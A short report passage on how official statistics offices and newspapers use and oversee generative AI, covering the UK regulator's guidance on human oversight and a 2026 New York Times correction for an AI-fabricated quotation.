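Official statistics offices have also begun to use AI for text. The Australian Bureau of Statistics uses generative AI to develop and review written content, according to its AI transparency statement. In the United Kingdom, the Office for Statistics Regulation's *State of the Statistical System 2026* (2026) describes AI in official statistics as still used mainly for research, testing and administrative support, not routine production. According to the regulator's *Innovation and regulatory evolution*, its updated guidance will cover quality assurance, human oversight and clear accountability for outputs. An office would still have to turn these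 principles into a procedure, for example by naming who signs off each generated figure and which query that person has to run.

Errors have reached print at newspapers with detailed rules. Arab News' *NYT warns freelancers over AI use following string of accidents* (2026) reports that a May 2026 correction in the *New York Times* revealed that an article by its Canada bureau chief contained a quotation fabricated by AI. A quotation is usually easier to check than a figure, because an editor can search for the words in a recording or transcript, while checking an invented percentage may require a calculation. The newspaper later reminded freelancers that they may not use AI tools to draft, edit or rephrase their writing. Staff journalists have separate guidelines and a set of approved tools.
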